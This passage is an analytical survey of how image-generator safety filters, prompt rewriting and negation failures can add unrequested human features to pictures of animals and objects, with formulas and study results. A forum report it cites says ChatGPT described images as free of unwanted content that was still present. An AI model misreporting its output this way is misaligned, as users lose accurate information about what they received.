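The researchers then added "Do not stereotype animals" to two of the six prompts. The wise animals now included kangaroos, gorillas and octopuses, and the mischievous ones included koalas and hamsters. A short instruction can therefore change which animal DALL·E 3 draws. Aman and colleagues did not examine the rewritten prompts, so it is unclear whether the dog had come from GPT-4's rewriting or from the image model. Sheng and colleagues' method of suppressing the rewriting would show which.

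Language models often assign a gender to animals in stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a short story about a talking bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit whose gender the prompt left open. Across 23,800 stories, the models called the animal "he" in 40.6% and "she" in 2.2%. They used "it" or "they" in 38.2% and no pronoun in 19%. The preference was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote masculine characters in 65.2% of its stories. When about 1,300 people continued an almost identical story, 39.9% chose masculine pronouns and 13.4% chose feminine ones.

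If a rewriter expands "a bear at the shops" and calls the bear "he", the image model may add a tie or a moustache. The gender would come from the language model's tendencies, not from the user or a rule about people. The instruction to adjust only human descriptions would not prevent this, since GPT-4 would be adding a detail about a bear. Finkley and colleagues studied only text, so nobody has yet shown that the pronouns lead to masculine-looking animals in pictures.

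### Rewriting in newer systems

By late 2025, some image generators no longer needed a separate step to rewrite prompts. Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and several others use a language model as their text encoder and give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, for interpreting the user's prompt. The language model passes numbers to the image network, so there may be no rewritten prompt to read.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues tested four such generators and four with older text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations and made ten images from each prompt with every generator. The generators with language models produced more skewed mixes of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot identify the cause.

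In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the system prompt and left the rest of the system unchanged, and the encoded text became less strongly associated with one gender. They also had the language model turn its numbers back into words. For neutral prompts, the words often included a gender that the user had not given, and the demographic details matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time. An instruction that only asks for a helpful description, with no rule on descent or gender, can evidently introduce assumptions about people.

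Their remedy, FairPro, replaces the fixed instructions with new ones for each prompt. The language model first identifies stereotypes the prompt might trigger, then writes instructions that vary only details the user didn't specify. For "a female data engineer", the gender stays the same while the age and ethnicity may change. This reduced the skew, and Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 0.877 to 0.874.

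FairPro is more selective than a rule that applies to every person, but it still depends on the language model detecting when a prompt needs correcting. It should find nothing to correct in "a fox in a forest", but it might detect the usual stereotypes about doctors in "a fox working as a doctor" and write instructions about gender and ethnicity that would then apply to the fox. This is a guess, because Park and colleagues tested only prompts about people.

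Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from its Azure cloud service on 4 March 2026 and directs customers to OpenAI's GPT-Image models. DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt with every response, so programmers could see additions such as an unrequested Filipino man. According to Microsoft, a model that does not return this text does not have the rewriting feature, but Huang and colleagues report that GPT-Image rewrites prompts internally without returning the result. These statements can both be true if Microsoft means only the feature it documents for its own customers. Users of GPT-Image cannot check whether its instructions still include a rule on descent and gender, though they could request a few hundred images of potato kings and count the people in them.

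## Filters that block or steer the finished image, 2022 to 2024

Some safety measures use a classifier to check the finished picture for sexual or violent content, rather than rewriting the prompt. If the classifier flags the picture, the system can block it or generate another one, steering the noise removal away from the forbidden content. Only steering can create an artefact (a visible fault caused by the method itself), because blocking leaves the user with no picture.

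Blocking changes the mix of pictures that users see. If a filter withheld half of the tench pictures with a shirtless angler and let all the others through, users would see fewer shirtless anglers, even though the filter hadn't altered any picture.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In 2022 many people ran Stable Diffusion through Diffusers, a software library from the company Hugging Face that included a safety checker. The code for Hugging Face's *safety checker* is short. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector, and the checker compares this vector with 17 fixed ones, each of which stands for a forbidden concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The checker blocks the picture if, for any of the 17 concepts,

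similarity − threshold + a > 0

Each concept has its own threshold, and the adjustment a is normally zero. According to a comment in the code, raising a makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. Three other "special care" concepts cannot block a picture themselves, but a match with one of them raises a to 0.01. A picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.2 would therefore normally pass, but would be blocked if it also matched a special-care concept. When the checker blocks a picture, it sets every pixel to zero, so the user gets a black rectangle.

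The developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to *sd nsfw*, a copy of the documentation for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The code contains the concepts' vectors but not their names, so a user whose picture turned black could not easily find out why.

Harmless pictures of animals can set off the checker. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) says she asked for a picture of dolphins for a blog post and got a black box. The picture's vector was probably too close to one of the 17 vectors it checks against, but which one remained unclear. In the forum thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user reports that the checker accepted a toy cat riding a bicycle but flagged one flying a plane. Another user suspected that the prompt's wording was too close to pornographic language, but the checker never receives the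 prompt, so the wording could have mattered only through the picture it produced.

Stability AI acknowledges that its commercial service also sometimes flags harmless images, which it then blurs or withholds. Blurring removes detail and cannot add fingers. *Content not permitted with "make a story about a prince*, a post by Ivan_Smiljkovic on Google's developer forum, complains of blocked images of people and "even a single dog sometimes". In both cases the filter blurred or withheld the picture rather than distorting its subject. These reports show that false alarms on animals happen, but not how often.

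### DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual content

In 2023, OpenAI built a classifier for DALL·E 3 to detect what it calls racy images, those that could contain nudity or sexual content. A CLIP image encoder extracts features from the picture, and a small additional model turns them into a score. OpenAI kept the encoder frozen and trained only the small model. Training this way takes little compute, but if CLIP produces similar features for a hairless cat and a bare shoulder, the small model has little information to tell them apart.

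The main difficulty was labelling the training images. OpenAI first ran a text classifier on the prompts and assumed that unsafe prompts had produced racy pictures. But some had produced safe ones, so the image classifier was learning from wrong labels. OpenAI then turned to a Microsoft service that scores how likely an image is to be racy. Its yes-or-no labels were unreliable, so OpenAI ranked the images by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose a threshold for relabelling the rest.

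The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To correct this, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless images and 100,000 racy ones, and pasted a racy image over 20% of the area of each harmless one. To keep the classifier from learning to detect the pasting instead of the nudity, OpenAI made a second copy of each harmless image, with another harmless image pasted in the same place, and labelled it safe.

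The table shows the results after each change. The first two columns of figures come from one test set. The last column comes from 64 racy images that were hard to detect, many because the offensive area was small.

| Change to the classifier | Racy images detected | Harmless images flagged | Hard images detected (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels based on prompts) | 88.9% | 22.3% | 1 (1.6%) |
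| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 7 (10.9%) |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's scores | 87.4% | 9.6% | 24 (37.5%) |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 31 (48.4%) |
| Pasted patches | 88.1% | 10.4% | 41 (64.1%) |
| Three crops per picture | 88.1% | 10.4% | 50 (78.1%) |

False positives fell by more than half, and almost all of the improvement came from better training settings and cleaner labels. The pasted patches helped the classifier find ten more of the hard images and left the false positive rate about the same. The overall rate shows no sign of the extra false alarms on pink noses and bare paws that might be expected from training a classifier to notice small areas of skin.

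The last change was for pictures that are not square. The classifier had examined only the centre of each picture, so OpenAI had it examine three crops, such as left, centre and right, and keep the highest score. This could be a disadvantage for pictures of animals, because a crop might cut off a pig's head and leave only a pink flank, which is harder to recognise as a pig. The false positive rate did not rise in this test, but if most of the test images were square, the extra crops would have made little difference.

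A false positive rate of 10.4% would be high for everyday pictures, but the harmless images in OpenAI's test may have been unusually hard to classify. OpenAI did not describe those images or report a separate rate for animals or objects.

### The second pass

One reason for the classifier was that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images that nobody had requested. OpenAI gives three prompts that could lead to them: a person enjoying a picnic in a park, a close-up of a shocked woman called Sarah, and two men chasing a woman. The fault affected images of all genders but was most noticeable with women. This is also unrequested human content, although all three prompts ask for people.

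When the classifier flags a picture, the system submits the same prompt again with a special setting switched on. The image model then uses classifier guidance, which steers each noise-removal step according to the classifier's verdict. OpenAI calls its algorithm "bespoke" and published no formula, but says it is based on the method in Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). In its standard form, applied to this case, that method calculates

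steered prediction = ε(z, c) − s · σ · ∇ log p(safe | z)

As before, z is the noisy image, c is the prompt and ε(z, c) is the predicted noise. The term p(safe | z) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image is safe, σ is the amount of noise left, and s is the strength of the steering. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number for every value in the image. Each number shows how strongly, and in which direction, changing that value would affect the classifier's estimate. Because the system removes the predicted noise from the image, subtracting the gradient from the prediction adds the gradient to the image.

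A little algebra shows what happens in a false alarm. Suppose the classifier calculates a raw score g and converts it into a probability p that the picture is sexual, using the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^−g). Then

∇ log p(safe | z) = −p · ∇g

The push is therefore proportional to p. If the classifier gives a fox a 2% probability of being sexual and a hairless cat 90%, the push on the cat is 45 times as strong, assuming ∇g is about the same size for both. The formula does not reduce the push when the classifier is wrong.

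Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images because steering begins long before the picture is clear. A classifier trained only on finished pictures may misjudge a half-formed image of an animal, and OpenAI did not explain how it dealt with this problem.

In the launched version of DALL·E 3, the rate of unintended sexual content on an adversarial set of prompts dropped to 0.7%. OpenAI did not give the earlier rate and had also made other changes, so the contribution of the second pass is unknown. It planned to keep adjusting the thresholds to control the risk without "drops in quality". OpenAI evidently considered a loss of quality possible, but it did not report any or publish an example of a distorted image.

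The system steers an image of a fox only if the classifier flags the first version. The user then gets a different fox with no explanation. The new fox may also differ because the second run started from new random noise, which changes the picture even without steering.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

A system can also steer every picture, whether or not a filter flags it. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, presents such a method for Stable Diffusion as an alternative to the black rectangle. Schramowski told CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, that the existing checker simply blocked pictures. The magazine gives the example of a user who types "Asian woman" and unexpectedly gets nothing. The researchers also avoided using the checker to grade their own results because of its "high false positive rate", according to the paper's 2023 supplement.

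Their method needs no separate classifier. It relies on what the image model has already learned about a list of 20 unwanted things, including "nudity", "blood", "theft" and "cruelty". At each step the network predicts the noise three times: without a prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with the list S. The system combines the three by adding a safety term γ to the basic guidance formula:

guided prediction = ε(z) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

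γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The bracket in the second line is the direction towards the unwanted things, so subtracting γ moves the picture away from them. The factor μ determines where this happens. For each value in the image, the system calculates the difference d = ε(z, c) − ε(z, S) and sets

μ = min(1, |s · d|) if d < λ, and μ = 0 otherwise

With a strength s of 1,000 and a threshold λ of 0.01, a difference of −0.0004 gives μ = 0.4, a difference of −0.005 gives the maximum of 1, and a difference of 0.02 gives no steering. The cap at 1 is meant to prevent artefacts. The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes the cap.

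Two more controls affect how much the picture changes. A warm-up period delays the steering until after the first few steps, so that the composition can form first. Momentum carries part of the earlier steering into later steps, which helps remove things that take up much of the picture.

Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, generating ten images per prompt. They also calculated FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs, so a lower score is better.

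| Setting | Warm-up steps | s | λ | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

The true rate at the maximum setting may be well below 9%, since the researchers believed that the classifiers had flagged most of those images by mistake. One of the classifiers was NudeNet, a nudity detector. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) describes NudeNet, at a low threshold, as so strict that it can flag irrelevant content.

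The method is much weaker against deliberate attacks. In a test by Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026), it reduced the average success rate of prompts meant to produce sexual images only from 67.6% to 59.8%. A stronger setting might have reduced it further, but stronger settings also alter harmless pictures more. At the maximum setting, λ is so high that the method steers almost the whole image from the first step, whatever the prompt.

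The evidence on image quality is mixed. FID got steadily worse, but in a survey about 64% of judgements rated the maximum setting's images as equal to or better than the originals. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that making images safer did not reduce their quality. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss of quality. The medium setting removed 58% of unsafe images and the maximum removed 92%, but FID worsened from 24.0 to 33.4 and the images matched their prompts less well. A worse FID does not necessarily mean distorted subjects, because FID also rises if the images become more cheerful than real photographs.

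### How a false alarm could change an animal or object

Steering spoils a picture of an animal only if the system mistakes part of the animal for forbidden content and the change that makes the picture look safer also makes the animal look wrong.

If the classifier mistook a dog's short tan fur for skin in a close-up, the gradient would steer the image towards fur that looked less like skin, such as darker or coarser fur. The dog might end up with patchy fur, which would be an artefact but not a human feature.

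Animals with bare skin are at greater risk of being given clothes. In pictures of people, clothes are a strong sign that an image is not sexual. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that their medium setting could turn a nude into a person in a bikini, while stronger settings produced more cloth, such as a dress. The same steering might add a garment to a pig or a hairless cat. Fur or a blanket would also cover the skin, so the result would depend on which covering was most probable under the image model.

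If an image shows a vase with curves like a torso's, steering might flatten the curves. It might also turn the vase into a clothed figure if the half-formed picture already looked more like a body than a vase. This is the most direct way a safety filter could add a person.

Steering away from sexual content should usually make human features rarer, because sexual images show people. The prompt also still influences every step, so a request for a pig keeps guiding the picture towards a pig. Distortion becomes more likely when the safety steering is strong enough to overcome the prompt's influence. According to the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a momentum scale above 0.5 is likely to produce "significant image artifacts", and the strong and maximum settings both use exactly 0.5.

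### Evidence from harmless prompts

The best evidence on animals comes from Yousaf and colleagues, who tested eight existing safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used about 4,000 harmless prompts and a second, question-answering model to check whether each requested detail was in the picture. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the score in the category "Ani.", presumably animals, fell from 82.8 to 80.0. Objects fell from 78.9 to 77.3 and shapes from 58.0 to 52.2. Steering therefore made the model slightly worse at drawing harmless things, but this test, like most others, did not check for unrequested content.

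Most of the methods that permanently alter the model did more damage. The lowest animal score, 66.1, came from a method that retrains the text encoder. Another such method, designed to remove sexual content, lost the most on pictures of food, scoring 71.1 compared with 84.1 for the unaltered model. Yousaf and colleagues found that retraining had pushed the vectors for different prompts closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. In one example, a picture of a bird lacked the yellow beak specified in the prompt, yet it received a higher automatic CLIP score than the correct picture.

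Chen and colleagues' results suggest that stronger steering is also less precise. They measured how much each setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals, and how much it reduced harmless exposed parts, such as feet and bellies. The reduction was 12.0 percentage points greater for the sexual parts at the medium setting, but only 3.8 points greater at the maximum. These were pictures of people, but an animal's bare belly could plausibly be removed in the same way.

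Newer methods seem to affect harmless pictures less. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a system that, like DALL·E 3, steers only after a detector raises an alarm. It produced an image for every harmless prompt, and its developers call the effect of the few false alarms on the scores negligible. *Steering Fields* (2026) reports that its method matched the unsteered model on 1,000 ordinary captions, while two rival methods scored 0.01 and 0.02 lower on how well pictures match their prompts. In the paper's examples, rival methods also changed the geometric structure of pictures made from explicit prompts, but these examples come from the developers of a competing method.

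A filter can seriously damage a few pictures while barely lowering the average score. If false alarms affected one harmless picture in 200 and lowered its score by 20%, the average would fall by only 0.1%. Most of the affected pictures might be of pigs and hairless cats, and a test with a thousand ordinary captions would include few of these animals.

Steering may change an animal's expression instead of distorting the animal. In the survey on Safe Latent Diffusion, people increasingly preferred the steered images as the steering became stronger. Schramowski and colleagues guessed that this was because the images showed more positive feelings, "for instance happy pets". Steering away from "suffering" could well make a dog look happier. A human smile on the dog would be an unwanted human feature, but the researchers did not count smiles or describe what a happy pet looked like.

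Because Safe Latent Diffusion is public, anyone could test the claim directly by generating pictures of pigs, hairless cats, short-haired dogs and curved vases, each made twice from the same random noise, once with the steering on and once with it off. People who don't know which is which could then count the garments, hands and faces. Using the same noise would separate the effect of the steering from ordinary variation between pictures.

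Meshy AI, a company that makes 3D models, says on its help page *NSFW Filter* that its filter usually blocks an uploaded picture it considers explicit, but may instead try to "sanitize" the picture before the 3D generator receives it. The resulting model can have distorted or missing body parts or a corrupted shape, or be an unrelated object. Meshy adds that the filter can mistake patterns, shadows and textures for explicit content and may misjudge a statue, so a harmless object could come out deformed.

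This differs from steering because the filter damages the picture before the 3D generator works from it. Meshy AI gives no examples or failure rate, and it mentions missing body parts but not added ones. Its account supports the claim that a filter can distort an object, but not that a filter can give it human features.

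## Instructions to leave people out, 2022 to 2026

Users can also try to keep people out of a picture by asking for this in the prompt, as in "a beach at dawn, no people". This often fails, and it may even make people more likely to appear, because the prompt contains the word "people".

### How the "no" gets lost

CLIP and similar text encoders learn from captions, which seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so an encoder that ignored the word "no" would make few mistakes in training. It could then give "a beach with no people" almost the same vector as "a beach with people". Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) note in *NegT2IBench* that CLIP-like encoders do little better than chance on captions containing a negation.

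The image network also learns from captions, and a caption that mentioned people would nearly always have come with a picture of people. Cross-attention has no operation for leaving something out, because its weights are never negative. The word "no" can cancel the influence of "people" only if the encoder or the image network has learned to do so.

A better encoder is not enough by itself. Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its usual encoder and with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Accuracy on their test was 14.5% with the usual encoder and 14.9% with NegationCLIP. The two versions ran at different guidance weights, so the comparison is rough, but a large benefit would probably have shown. Training on more negated captions may not solve the problem either, since *From No to Know* (2025) warns that models often learn superficial cues from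 such examples instead of the meaning.

### Lamps, tigers and cups that are not red

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measured how often generators ignore a negation. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used pairs of prompts, one that asked for something and one that excluded it, such as "a desk without a lamp". They made more than 900,000 images with six generators. People checked a sample of the images from two of the generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of those made from negated prompts.

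For all six generators, the researchers calculated an automatic score:

sensitivity = R₊ − R₋

R₊ is how confidently a set of recognition models detects the thing when the prompt asks for it, and R₋ is how confidently they detect it when the prompt excludes it. A perfect generator would score 1, and one that ignored the negation would score 0. The three downloadable generators scored at most 0.038. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.090, but Midjourney v7 did no better than the downloadable models. The automatic score understates success. In the sample that people checked, they found clear removal in 8.2% of cases, while the recognition models found it in 1.0%.

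On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times as high as the downloadable models. Its image model may be better at negation, or a language model may have rewritten "a desk without a lamp" to describe the desk without mentioning a lamp. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-Image rewrites prompts internally, which makes the second explanation plausible.

The 87.3% shows that generators ignore negations, but not that a negation makes the excluded thing more likely, since a desk might have a lamp on it anyway. Testing that would require a third prompt, "a desk", that doesn't mention lamps. Neither benchmark includes one, and Elfatairy and colleagues leave it for future work.

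Their results on colour nevertheless suggest that naming a thing to exclude it can make it more likely to appear. They compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", both of which required a cup in the image. Across eleven generator versions, 85.0% of images were correct when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3% when it excluded one. The 15% failure rate for positive prompts includes every kind of error, so if missing or surplus cups were no more common with negated prompts, at least 54% of the images from negated prompts failed because they showed the forbidden colour. The test used ten colours, so a generator given no colour word would presumably choose the forbidden one much less often, unless it was the object's usual colour.

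Negation lowered accuracy much more in some generators than in others. The table shows the share of correct images for prompts with a single requirement, averaged over colours, materials and four kinds of spatial or size relation.

| Generator | Requirement stated positively | Requirement negated |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
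| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |

Janus-Pro scored highest on negated prompts, but its drop from positive to negated prompts was small partly because it did poorly on positive ones. A generator that often fails to make a cup red when asked will also make it red by mistake less often.

Neither benchmark focuses on people. Gautam and colleagues mention an advertisement without children as a case where the failure would matter, but their catalogue mainly covers things like vehicles, tools, plants and buildings. Elfatairy and colleagues negated only properties and relations and never asked for an object to be absent.

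Users can easily misjudge whether "no people" works. In Onoda and colleagues' count, only 2.2% of images from prompts without people showed a person. If adding "no people" to a fox prompt raised that share to 10%, nine out of ten pictures would still have no people in them, and a user who made only a few would probably conclude that the instruction had worked. Elfatairy and colleagues chose their prompts to avoid this kind of accidental success, which they illustrate with "a cup that is not flying".

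Positive wording is probably safer. Gautam and colleagues found that generators responded better to opposites, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", than to "no" or "not". The advantage is modest: FLUX.2 scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with "no" or "not", both close to zero. This suggests that "a deserted beach" should work better than "a beach with no people", and it also avoids the word "people". For a fox, "black paws" should be safer than "no human hands", since mentioning human hands could cause them to appear on the animal.

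### Negative prompts

Many programs for diffusion models have a separate box for a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. It became popular with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022. The user types "people" in this box, without "no", and the system puts the negative prompt n where the guidance formula normally uses no prompt:

guided prediction = ε(z, n) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

As before, z is the noisy image, c the ordinary prompt and w the guidance weight. The bracketed term now points from pictures that fit the negative prompt towards pictures that fit the ordinary one. The encoder doesn't have to handle negation, because the minus sign supplies it. At w = 1, the two terms with n cancel and the negative prompt has no effect, so the method works only with guidance switched on.

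In the earlier invented example, 40% of horse pictures showed a rider, and guidance at w = 2 raised this to about 98%. If the user enters "rider" as a negative prompt, and 99% of pictures that match the word show a rider, the same idealised formula gives a share of about 0.4% with a rider.

Real systems fall well short of this. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, asked Stable Diffusion 2 to remove objects from pictures it had already made, using 1,000 prompts from each of six collections. With the negative prompt active throughout, the object disappeared in about 63% of cases according to GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, and in 80% according to people. (The paper's caption assigns these figures to a different method, but its text and its calculated ratios fit this reading.)

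One reason for the failures is that negative prompts take effect late. The system makes a separate prediction for each prompt at each step, so the ordinary prompt can affect the negative prompt's prediction only through the unfinished picture. In one example, "glasses" affected the area of a woman's head within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was the negative prompt. Across ten pairs of prompts, negative prompts for objects had the most influence at about step 5 of 30.

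The negative prompt then removes the object by cancelling the part of the ordinary prediction that would have drawn it. This works only if its effect reaches the right part of the picture early enough. When it reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, the plant disappeared, but in another picture it didn't reach the right place until step 8, and only fine details changed.

A negative prompt can also create the thing it names. Ban and colleagues took a picture of a person without glasses and used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. The finished picture had glasses. They call this reverse activation and explain it in two stages. Early on, there are no glasses to remove, so subtracting the pattern of glasses leaves a glasses-shaped mark, much as adding it would. The network begins to restore this mark as if it were the start of an object, but the negative prompt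 suppresses the object while it is active. Once the negative prompt stops, the network keeps forming the object, because its predictions at neighbouring steps are very similar.

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes using this effect deliberately to make more unusual pictures. The effect should seldom be a problem for someone who wants a fox without people, because an ordinary negative prompt stays active until the end of image generation. Ban and colleagues showed the effect only in a few examples and measured its first stage on five pairs of prompts, all with Stable Diffusion 2.

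Starting the negative prompt late avoids the problem and changes less of the rest of the picture. When Ban and colleagues applied it only from step 5 to step 15, GPT-4V judged the result closer to the original picture in about 83% of comparisons. But the object disappeared less often, in 54% of cases according to GPT-4V and 65% according to people. Safe Latent Diffusion's warm-up period involves the same trade-off. Its maximum setting has no warm-up, so it starts steering during the early steps that Ban and colleagues found risky.

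### Hands near the camera and human mouths on dragons

DALL·E 3's users had only the prompt to work with. One user wrote in a long thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Collection of Dall-E 3 prompting tips, issues and bugs (check first post)*, that the model did not understand "not", "no" or "without", and that most things named in a prompt ended up in the picture. The user also reported that asking for no text produced more text, and that ChatGPT would then describe the picture as free of the unwanted thing when it was still there.

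Some of the thread's examples show unwanted human features that came from literal readings of words meant to describe the viewpoint or the task. The phrase "close to the camera" could add a camera or a hand, while "close to us" placed the subject correctly. A prompt that began with an instruction like "create an image" sometimes produced brushes and even a hand painting the picture.

Training data could explain both. If captions describe what is visible, the word "camera" usually accompanies a picture of a camera, often in somebody's hands. Prompt rewriting could also contribute to the painting hand, because the user reports that GPT often added "create an image" and negations to prompts. A user who asked for a dragon might then get a human hand because of GPT's wording.

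The user complained most about faces. DALL·E 3 tended to give creatures the same smooth, plastic-looking human mouth and nose, even when the prompt described a different face. Calling a head dragon-like was not enough, but describing the head, face, mouth and nose in turn helped. Monstrous faces were easier to get than attractive ones. The user also recommended writing "creature from a unknown species" instead of "alien", to steer the generator toward a body that isn't human.

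Prompt rewriting is a less likely cause here, because GPT's wording varies between requests while the mouth reportedly stayed much the same. The user had also told GPT to leave prompts unchanged, although Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not always follow such a request. The mouth is more likely to be a default learned in training. Cartoons, films and toys often give animals and monsters human mouths so that they can speak and smile, and a model trained on pictures of them would learn to add such mouths too.

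The user suspected that OpenAI had "over trained" the model to make its pictures attractive. Developers often use a similar process called preference tuning. People choose the better of two pictures, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the generator to score higher. If people prefer faces with a clear human expression, tuning could make such faces more common on dragons too. The preference for attractive creatures would also explain why monstrous ones were less likely to look human. But OpenAI's DALL·E 3 paper deals with captions and doesn't describe preference tuning, so this explanation remains a guess.

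Preference tuning might also do little to teach a generator to leave things out. Elfatairy and colleagues compared six automatic scores, some of them trained on human preferences, with people's judgements of 600 images. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best of the six reached 27.7, compared with 65.1 for a method that checked each requirement separately. The six scores could not distinguish images that respected a negation from images that violated it, so a generator tuned to raise such a score could include a forbidden person with little or no penalty. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of failures with negation, counting and spatial relations, argues that current generators are optimised to make plausible-looking pictures, which makes them poorly suited to strict logical requirements.

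The thread cannot show how common these faults were because it contains selected examples, mostly from one user who made fantasy pictures and wrote prompts that GPT translated into English. DALL·E 3 did not let users change one word in a prompt and regenerate the picture from the same random noise, so the user could not isolate the effect of "camera" or "no". People outside OpenAI also could not compare the model before and after tuning, which would separate the influence of the training data from that of people's preferences.

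### Rabbits with human ears

Some users want human parts on animals, and generators have become much better at providing them. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 prompts from 2022 tests of DALL·E 2. ChatGPT had three tries at each prompt, and when a picture was wrong, Davis described the mistake. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024, when it still used DALL·E 3, and on four in July 2025, when it used the new generator built into GPT-4o.

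For "a rabbit with human ears", all three tries failed in 2024. In 2025, the first picture showed roughly human ears, but they were as long as a rabbit's. The second picture was correct. "A cat with human hands instead of paws" took two tries in 2024 and one in 2025. ChatGPT failed in both years to draw an aeroplane with an eagle's wings, because it kept the ordinary wings as well.

These results are only indirectly relevant to unwanted human features. A generator that can attach each part to the right animal should make fewer mistakes when a prompt mentions both a person and an animal. But a prompt for an ordinary cat doesn't mention hands, so the generator has no instruction about them to follow. The ability to mix parts on request could even raise the risk of unwanted human features. DALL·E 3 may have failed in 2024 because it had learned very strongly that rabbits have rabbit ears. If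 so, it would also have been unlikely to give a rabbit human ears by accident. A more flexible model can draw the mixture when asked, so it is at least able to draw it unasked.

Counting human hands in pictures of ordinary cats would be a direct test, but it would need many more images than Davis made. If 1% of such pictures contained human hands, a set of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

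Two of the 17 prompts are more relevant because they ask ChatGPT to leave out something that normally comes with the subject. Asked for a violin with no bridge, the part that holds up the strings, ChatGPT drew the bridge in all three tries in 2024 but left it out on the first try in 2025. Asked for a bicycle with no wheels, it still drew the front wheel in its first picture in 2025. None of its bicycle pictures was fully correct, although by the third try Davis's only complaint was about the chain. The new generator might also be able to leave an angler's hand out of a picture of a tench, but two prompts are too few to show how reliably.

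### ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 2.6 and their rivals

OpenAI said in April 2025 that its new generator was "much better at instruction following" than DALL·E 2 and 3 (OpenAI's *Generate images with GPT Image* (2025)). It has claimed further improvements since, and its advice to users now contradicts the forum thread. Its *Gpt-image-1.5 Prompting Guide* recommends stating exclusions explicitly, such as "no watermark". The *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, for the models released in November 2026, gives the same advice. A sample prompt for a clothing advertisement ends by excluding extra text, watermarks and unrelated logos. The guide lists no negative prompt setting, so users have to put exclusions in the prompt itself.

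This advice is hard to reconcile with GPT-Image-1.5's score of 0.093 in Gautam and colleagues' test. OpenAI may have chosen easier exclusions, such as "no watermark", which can succeed by accident because many pictures would have no watermark anyway. An ambulance or a lamp is part of the scene that the benchmark's prompts describe. People also didn't check GPT-Image-1.5's pictures in that study, and the automatic score tends to miss successes, so the score is better evidence that GPT-Image-1.5 did better than the downloadable models than of how often it failed.

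ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, added a thinking mode that plans a picture before drawing it. The mode could turn "no people" into a description of an empty beach, or leave out an onlooker who doesn't belong in the scene. It could also introduce unwanted features, because OpenAI says it turns a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image", which means adding detail, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3. At launch only paying users had the mode, according to The Next Web, so two people with the same prompt could get different additions.

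The guide to GPT-Image-2.6 shows how planning can affect unrequested details. OpenAI made a paper-cut picture of a football team at three levels of "complexity", the setting for how much the model plans. At the low level, the trophy had a crown on it. At the medium level, it had a laurel wreath, and the players' shirts had crests. A large banner stood in front of the team at both of these levels, but was in the stands at the high level. The prompt mentioned none of these details. OpenAI made only one picture per level, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and the example doesn't show whether planning leads to more people or fewer.

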